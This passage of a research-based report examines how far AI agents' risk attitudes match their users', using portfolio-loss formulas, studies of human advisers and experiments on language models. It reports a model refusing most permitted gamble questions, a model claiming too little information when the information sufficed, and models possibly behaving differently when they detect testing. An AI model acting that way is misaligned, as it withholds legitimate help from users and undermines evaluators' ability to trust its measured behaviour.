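The mismatch costs the cautious user about 1.4% a year, which is like paying an annual fee of $1,400 on savings of $100,000. For comparison, Foerster and colleagues found that Canadian clients of financial advisers paid about 1.5% a year more than they would have for life cycle funds, which adjust the mix of stocks and bonds automatically as people age.

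The negative certainty equivalent means the user would be better off with no stocks than with the agent's portfolio. But the agent's average return is higher, so a company that judged it by average returns would count the mismatch as a success. Over 20 years, the agent's portfolio ends up 45% larger on average than the one the user wanted, yet it is worth about 25% less to the user. If stocks fall by 40%, the agent's portfolio loses 25%, while the one the user wanted loses 10%.

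To find the loss for any pair of attitudes, write w_u for the share the user wants and w_a for the share the agent chooses. Since m = R_u × v × w_u, the loss C(w_u) − C(w_a) simplifies to

Loss = ½ R_u v (w_a − w_u)².

Replacing the two shares with m/(R_u v) and m/(R_a v) gives

Loss = (m² / 2v) × (R_u − R_a)² / (R_u R_a²).

In the example, m²/2v is 3.125%. The last fraction is 9/20 when the agent is too bold, which gives the 1.41%, and 9/50 when it is too cautious, which gives the 0.56%.

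Swapping the two coefficients changes the loss by a factor equal to their ratio, here 5/2. The bold agent therefore causes a larger loss than the cautious one for any pair of attitudes, as long as it can choose any share. For a single user, though, the loss depends only on how far the share is from the one they want, in either direction. Underestimating R still costs that user more than overestimating it by the same factor, because the share is proportional to 1/R. If the user's R is 5, an agent that halves it buys 25 points too much stock, which costs them 0.63% a year, while one that doubles it buys 12.5 points too little, which costs 0.16%.

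There is also a limit to how much an overly cautious agent can cost the user. The most cautious agent holds no stocks, which costs the user with R = 5 at most 0.63% a year. If a bold agent can borrow to buy more stocks, the user's loss has no limit. Whenever the agent holds more than twice the share of stocks the user wants, the user would have been better off with none.

A ban on borrowing can make excess caution the more expensive mistake. For example, a cautious user with R = 2 would ideally put 62.5% into stocks, while a bold user with R = 0.5 would ideally put in 250%, which the ban caps at 100%. An agent that acts boldly for the cautious user puts 100% into stocks and costs them only 0.56% a year, whereas one that acts cautiously for the bold user puts in 62.5% and costs them 1.27%. So a developer can't assume that excess caution is the cheaper mistake without checking which portfolios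 the agent may choose.

As with the robo-adviser's clients, we can't separate an agent's risk aversion from its beliefs by looking at its portfolio alone. An agent with the user's R of 5 would also put 62.5% in stocks if it expected them to return 12.5 percentage points more than the safe asset.

### How human delegates choose

Researchers have often compared the choices people make for others with those they make for themselves, and on average the difference is small. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reports that Polman and Wu's (2020) meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk*, found an average effect of d = 0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, found no overall difference across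 78 effects from 49 studies with 7,576 participants, although the results varied with the kind of decision and how the options were framed.

A smaller meta-analysis by Pavel Atanasov, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), covers 28 effects from 18 studies with 4,784 participants. People were slightly more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves (d = 0.15). The difference was larger when the other person could lose something (d = 0.33) and not significant when the other person could only gain.

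Most of this research used students and other laypeople. Mayiwar ran four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, including 271 financial advisers at a trade union and leaders at a hospital and a local government organisation. Each person chose between a safe and a risky option, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between choices made for oneself and for others, though the advisers picked the risky option less often for clients than for themselves when the analysis used only their yes-or-no choices. The smallest difference each experiment could reliably detect ranged from about 0.25 to 0.39 standard deviations, so the experiments could easily have missed one as small as Polman and Wu's.

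A small average difference does not show that delegates give people what they want. If half the delegates are too bold for their clients and half are too cautious, the average difference can be zero even though every client has a mismatch. Polman and Wu also found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with the choices they made for those others. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* interprets this as a sign that people don't follow a strong norm of deference.

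Buckle and Luhan (2023), in *Do as I Do*, directly tested how closely people's investments for someone else match that person's own choices. They gave 200 people in the United Kingdom £2.25 each to invest or keep. An investment had a two-in-three chance of being lost and a one-in-three chance of earning 250% on top of the original stake. Each participant invested first for themselves and then for another participant (the "client"). When investing for the client, participants knew how much the client had invested when choosing alone, and they had none of their own money at stake.

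On average, people invested similar amounts for themselves (£1.12) and for others (£1.07), but just 22 of the 200 delegates followed their client's choice exactly. Delegates invested an average of £0.89 for clients who had wanted to invest nothing, and only £1.26 for clients who had invested the full £2.25. In the researchers' statistical model, an extra £1 in the delegate's own investment was associated with about 60p more for the client, while an extra £1 in the client's investment was associated with only 22p more.

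Indifference to the client probably doesn't explain the pattern, because it was similar among participants who scored as altruistic or prosocial on a separate test. About half of the participants thought their choice would earn the client more than the client's own choice would, and they gave their own preference even more weight. They were sometimes right about the earnings, since investing more pays more on average in this game. But a higher average can still leave a cautious client worse off, as with the bold investing agent.

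These participants were not professional money managers, and other experiments have found more deference. In one by Kling and colleagues, which Buckle and Luhan describe, 49% followed their client's preference exactly and another 38% tried to but misunderstood it. The clients had described their risk attitude with a subjective profile instead of an amount. So a delegate that tries to defer can still get the attitude wrong.

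Professional advisers show a similar pattern with real money. Foerster and colleagues analysed records of more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients at four large Canadian financial institutions. Advisers responded somewhat to their clients' attitudes, as the least risk-tolerant clients held about 40% of their portfolio in risky assets and the most risk-tolerant held 80%. But risk tolerance, age, income and the other recorded client traits together explained only 12% of the variation in this share. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 30%.

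Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk to one at the 75th changed a client's stock share by 20 percentage points. By the portfolio formula, a client with R = 5 who holds 20 points more stock than they want loses 0.4% a year.

To test whether cautious clients simply seek out cautious advisers, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. Their portfolios became less like those of the old adviser's clients and more like those of the new adviser's clients, so advisers were at least partly responsible for how their clients invested.

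In an earlier version of the paper, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) also compared clients' portfolios with the personal portfolios that many advisers held at their own firms. Clients held about 2.5 percentage points more in risky assets for every 10 points more that their adviser held, after allowing for the clients' own traits. This could reflect the adviser's risk attitude or beliefs about returns. Pay may also matter. Advisers aged 60 or older put about 10 points more of their clients' money into risky assets than the youngest advisers did, and differences in the advisers' own portfolios did not explain this. The researchers suggest that stock funds pay higher commissions and that advisers close to retirement worry less about their reputation.

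Developers can run the adviser comparison on AI agents without waiting to see how the investments turn out. They can give several agents the same instructions from a cautious user, then do the same with a bold user's instructions. If the portfolios differ more between agents than between users, they mostly reflect the agents' own risk attitudes or beliefs about returns. To find out which, developers can repeat the test with every agent using the same forecast of returns.

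## What risk attitudes do language models bring, and can they take on a user's?

Many AI agents now run on large language models, which have no β or α that a designer could set. Researchers can still measure a model's risk attitude much as they measure a person's, by having it choose between options such as a sure 40 and an even chance of 100. They can also tell the model something about a user and check whether its choices change.

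### Twenty tokens or a sure amount

In their token test, Mikaelson and colleagues asked each model 50 times to choose between each sure amount and the even chance of 20. The amounts were whole numbers, so a model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 but takes a sure 10 gets an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the estimate was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

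Newer models also tend to give steadier answers. Across repeats of the same questions, the certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 was the least steady of the four frontier models tested, at 0.31. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the reported figures are standard deviations, so lower means steadier.) Opus 5's certainty equivalent also moved by 0.95 tokens depending on which option came first, and by 1.46 depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately. Neither change affected the other three models.

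Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they calculate expected values and pick the higher one, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. Older models could usually do this calculation too. When they chose the option with the lower expected value, most had calculated correctly but then let details of the situation override the result. Among choices that followed expected value, the share of explanations that didn't discuss the situation rose from 35% for the older GPT-4o to 93% for the newer GPT-5.6. But a model's explanation may not reflect how it made its choice.

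The frontier models became more risk-averse as the stakes grew. In a separate test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, in dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the expected value was $10, but had a risk premium of about 8% at $10 million. Over the same range, the premium rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. For comparison, a person with logarithmic utility would give up 13.4% of the expected value at any scale. A company that tested Sonnet 5 only with small sums would therefore underestimate how cautious it is with large ones.

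### Choosing for a person

The researchers also told models that the tokens would go to a human or to another AI, and asked them to estimate what that recipient would prefer. These are some of the resulting certainty equivalents:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
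| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models, including Llama 4 Maverick, were more cautious for a human than for themselves. The other four, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, made no meaningful distinction between the two. If Opus 5 scaled its valuations in proportion to the amounts, its 7.98 would become about 40 for a 50% chance of 100, so it would be almost indifferent between that gamble and the sure 40.

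The prompt contained no information about the person, so the extra caution reflects an assumption about people in general. On the token scale, Kate's certainty equivalent of 30 becomes 6, and Lena's 45 becomes 9. Opus 5 would take too much risk for Kate and too little for Lena. GPT-5.6 Sol would suit Lena better than Opus 5 would, but it would suit Kate worse.

Realistic detail affected Opus 5's choices more than those of the other models. Across thirteen short scenarios, most models stayed close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one of those six, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a certain return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. In one run, Opus 5 took a certain 6%, although it had noted that the gamble averaged 7%. Its stated reason was that a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini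 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in this scenario.

This caution may come from how Opus 5 values the outcomes rather than from its attitude to risk, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

The researchers left a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, out of the main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused 69% of the token questions when choosing for a human, while Opus 5 refused none. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, so the wording probably triggered the refusals, rather than the risk itself.

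### Portfolios and one-letter answers

Buchanan and Foster found more caution in a different task. They gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The model had to answer with a single letter, so it could not reason first. Seven were open-weight models, most of them small. The other five were commercial models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all older than the frontier models in the token test.

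For each model, the researchers estimated β in the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A β of zero means risk neutrality. All twelve estimates were positive, ranging from 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B).

Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 12% and 30%. The formula favours the safer portfolio if β is above 0.0053. GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, would tend to pick the safer one, while GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, would tend to pick the riskier one. A user who switched to the cheaper model from the same developer could end up with a different investment.

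The order of the options also affected the choices. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair of portfolios to the open models twice, with the positions swapped. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the models always picked it. When the pair involved a trade-off, they chose the same position both times, and so switched portfolios, in 14% of cases. This rose to 42% when the two portfolios were about equally good by the formula.

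For some models, the format of the question mattered even more. Presenting the portfolios in a compact table instead of full sentences cut the β of Llama 3.1 (8B) from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost risk-neutral. The β of Qwen 3 (8B) barely changed, from 0.0031 to 0.0033. To learn an agent's risk attitude, a developer should therefore test the agent with the formats it will receive in use.

### Why the two studies differ

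The age of the models explains part of the difference, since GPT-4.1 was also risk-averse in the token test. But both studies tested Qwen3-8B, which was risk-neutral with tokens and risk-averse with portfolios.

This does not seem to be because the models lacked room to reason. When Buchanan and Foster let four of them explain their reasoning before answering, all four remained risk-averse. β rose from 0.0031 to 0.0039 for Qwen 3 (8B) and fell by more than 40% for Llama 3.1 (8B) and Ministral 3.

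The topic of the choice is a more likely explanation. Investment was also the topic that made GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash cautious in the realistic scenarios. Models' training text contains a lot of investment advice, as Mikaelson and colleagues point out, and very little advice about imaginary tokens.

The token test may also be too coarse to detect mild risk aversion. Suppose a model with β = 0.003 treated one token like one percentage point of return. The gamble would be worth 10 − 0.003 × 200 = 9.4 to it, a sure 9 would be worth 8.8, and a sure 10 would be worth 9.7. The model would choose the gamble over a sure 9 and a sure 10 over the gamble, so the test would classify it as risk-neutral. The same holds for any β from zero up to about 0.0084, which covers ten of the twelve models. Tokens and percentage points have no real exchange rate, so this does not prove that the two studies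 agree. But mild caution is easy to miss when the stakes are small, and caution also increased with the amounts in the dollar gambles.

### Average models and varied users

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through hidden wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money among investments. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and chose how cautiously or boldly to act. The researchers measured how bold the actions were at each level of perceived danger, to avoid mistaking an agent that overlooks a danger for one that accepts it.

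The people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models clustered near the human average. Most models also stayed in the same order, from cautious to bold, across the three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest of the six in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

Six models would probably span a narrower range than 100 people even if both groups varied equally, so the comparison somewhat overstates the difference. Two other studies avoid this problem by running many copies of each model. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had 100 copies of Llama 3.3 (70B) play a foraging game in which larger rewards came with a higher risk of attack. The copies' risk preferences varied a little over half as much as those of 764 human players. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*,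 gave copies of three older models the demographic profiles of 40 real people and had them set minimum prices in an auction. The standard deviation of these prices was 23 for the people, 12 for GPT-4o, and 8 for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, even though each copy had a different profile.

A model with a risk attitude near the human average may be a reasonable starting point for a new user. But very cautious and very bold users can't expect to find one that suits them by trying several, so they need a way to change their model's attitude.

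### Instructions, examples and fine-tuning

The easiest way to give a model a user's risk attitude is to tell it how cautious to be. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tried this in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* with six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The models filled in Grable and Lytton's questionnaire, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Llama 3.1 (8B Instruct) scored 25.6 without special instructions, 42.2 when told to be bold, and 14.7 when told to be cautious.

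Each of the 13 questions gives at least one point, so 14.7 is close to the lowest possible score. A user who is a little more careful than average could therefore get an agent that avoids almost every risk. The researchers used only bold, neutral and cautious instructions, so their results do not show whether a milder instruction would have had a smaller effect.

Okada and colleagues had more success with finer steps. They wrote eight descriptions of a person's attitude to risk, and the model's measured willingness to take risks rose steadily from the most cautious description to the boldest. They used three of the descriptions in their main experiment, where players could choose among nine numbered locations, with higher numbers offering larger rewards but more danger.

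| Description in the prompt | Average location | Share of rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3.1 | 15% |
| Neutral | 4.5 | 27% |
| Bold | 7.2 | 58% |

Human players chose location 4.9 on average. A developer could use such a series of descriptions to set an agent's risk attitude by measuring the certainty equivalent that each description produces, then giving the agent the description whose certainty equivalent is closest to the user's. The developer would probably need to repeat the measurements for every new model and question format.

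An agent could also learn from examples of its user's choices. Wang and colleagues tested this by simulating a user with a utility function and generating that user's choices between many pairs of gambles. They put up to 40 of these choices into the prompt and asked the model to choose in the same way between new gambles. Adding more examples did not improve the model's predictions.

Larger models may do better. When Feng and colleagues gave theirs part of a real person's auction record, the models behaved more like people, though their behaviour still varied less than people's does. Those models are now old too, so neither study shows how well a current frontier model could learn a user's attitude from examples.

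Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the target choice, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to make that choice more probable relative to the alternative. With DPO, the models matched the target's choices between new gambles 85–98% of the time. The target's own choices included some randomness, so even a model with the correct utility function would have matched 94–100% of them.

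High agreement does not prove that the model has learned the right attitude, because people with quite different attitudes agree about most gambles. In an earlier example, an agent with half its user's risk aversion still made the same choice as the user about 94% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster provide stronger evidence by measuring the new attitude directly. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a cautious β of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on portfolios it had not seen in training. For a nearly risk-neutral target of 0.0001, they measured 0.000087. The training also penalised the model for favouring one position, which almost removed this bias. The cautious version took less than an hour to train and the nearly risk-neutral one about two and a half hours, so training a version for each type of user could be practical.

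Buchanan and Foster tested only portfolio choices. Wang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a questionnaire about risks in different parts of life and found that the effects of fine-tuning did not spread far beyond money. Models trained on bolder or more cautious gambles differed most in their willingness to take financial risks, and less on questions about health, recreation, ethics or social life. An agent fine-tuned on its user's investments may therefore keep its original risk attitude when it books trips.

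Fine-tuning also requires the developer to know the user's attitude. If a questionnaire wrongly estimates a user's β as 0.0045, successful training only makes the agent follow that wrong value more closely.

### Inferring an attitude from a persona

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested whether a model can guess a user's risk attitude from a description of them, which might let developers skip measuring it. The study used descriptions of 400 invented people, half men and half women, aged 20 to 60, and two small models, Llama 3 (8B) and OLMo 2 (7B).

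When asked directly about each person's risk attitude, Llama called 94.5% of the women risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. When it played the part of each person and invested $10, it put an average of $5.11 into stocks as the women and $6.33 as the men. In the same roles, it also chose between gambles and sure amounts. The curvature of utility for gains, estimated from these choices, was 1.219 for women and 1.218 for men. OLMo also showed large differences between women and men in the direct question and almost none in the gambles.

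A model's description of a user therefore doesn't show how the model will choose for them. An agent could tell a woman that she seems cautious and then take the same risks with her money as it would with a man's.

Liu and colleagues consider the lack of differences a failure and propose to correct it with DPO. Their method trains the model to favor statements that fit each person's attitude, but it takes that attitude from the model's own answers to the first question. The training would therefore preserve the model's tendency to label nearly all women risk-averse. This could make the agent's choices match its descriptions while moving them further from what many women want.

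### When the instructions leave the choice open

Most requests do not mention risk. Buchanan and Foster point out that people who delegate cannot state their preferences for every decision that might come up, and they cite a 2025 experiment by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra as evidence that leaving some unstated matters. The experiment by Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang in *Should I State or Should I Show?* studies the same problem from the user's side.

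Ideally, an agent would notice when its instructions do not settle a choice, and ask. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, used rankings to test whether four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, notice this. Suppose a user ranks ten items, and the model must judge whether the user would prefer a bundle of the first and tenth to a bundle of the second and third. The ranking does not determine the answer. In such cases, all four models almost always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even over a bundle of 20 other items. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

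Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer helped on some tasks, but on one it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer even when the information was sufficient. An agent that behaved like this would bother its user with unnecessary questions.

The study did not include gambles, but an agent that has only a ranking from Ines and Omar faces the same difficulty when choosing between the slow and the fast train. If it uses its own rule to make up for the missing information, such as picking the higher expected value, at least one of them may get the wrong train and never learn that the agent made an assumption.

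Users can also give instructions about risk without meaning to. Mikaelson and colleagues found that adding a sentence such as "your goal is to maximize X" accounted for most of the instability in some scenarios, including one about farming policy. A user who asks for "the highest return" may just want a good investment, but the agent may treat the request as an instruction to ignore risk.

### From gambles to long tasks

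The gamble tests leave out much of what an agent does. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even chances, so their results do not show how a model treats a 1% chance of disaster. They say that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent, and they cite research in which models' stated preferences had little relation to their behaviour when acting as agents. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

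A certainty equivalent also cannot show how an agent will plan over many steps. Two agents that both value a 50% chance of winning 100 at 30 may differ in whether they keep to a plan after bad luck, or in how they act when their budget runs low. To test for such differences, a developer has to give the agent a complete task, such as arranging a journey with several connections, and vary only the user's risk attitude.

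The foraging game comes closer to such a task because players had to learn the dangers from experience over 120 rounds. Okada and colleagues then put the agents in pairs for another 60 rounds. The two players chose separately, the pair went to the midpoint of their choices, and they shared the results. In both human and AI pairs, the cautious player became bolder and the bold player became more cautious, but the bold player moved further in human pairs and the cautious player moved further in AI pairs. If the same happens when agents plan a joint trip or investment for their users, a cautious user's agent may concede more than the user would have, even if it started with exactly the user's risk attitude.
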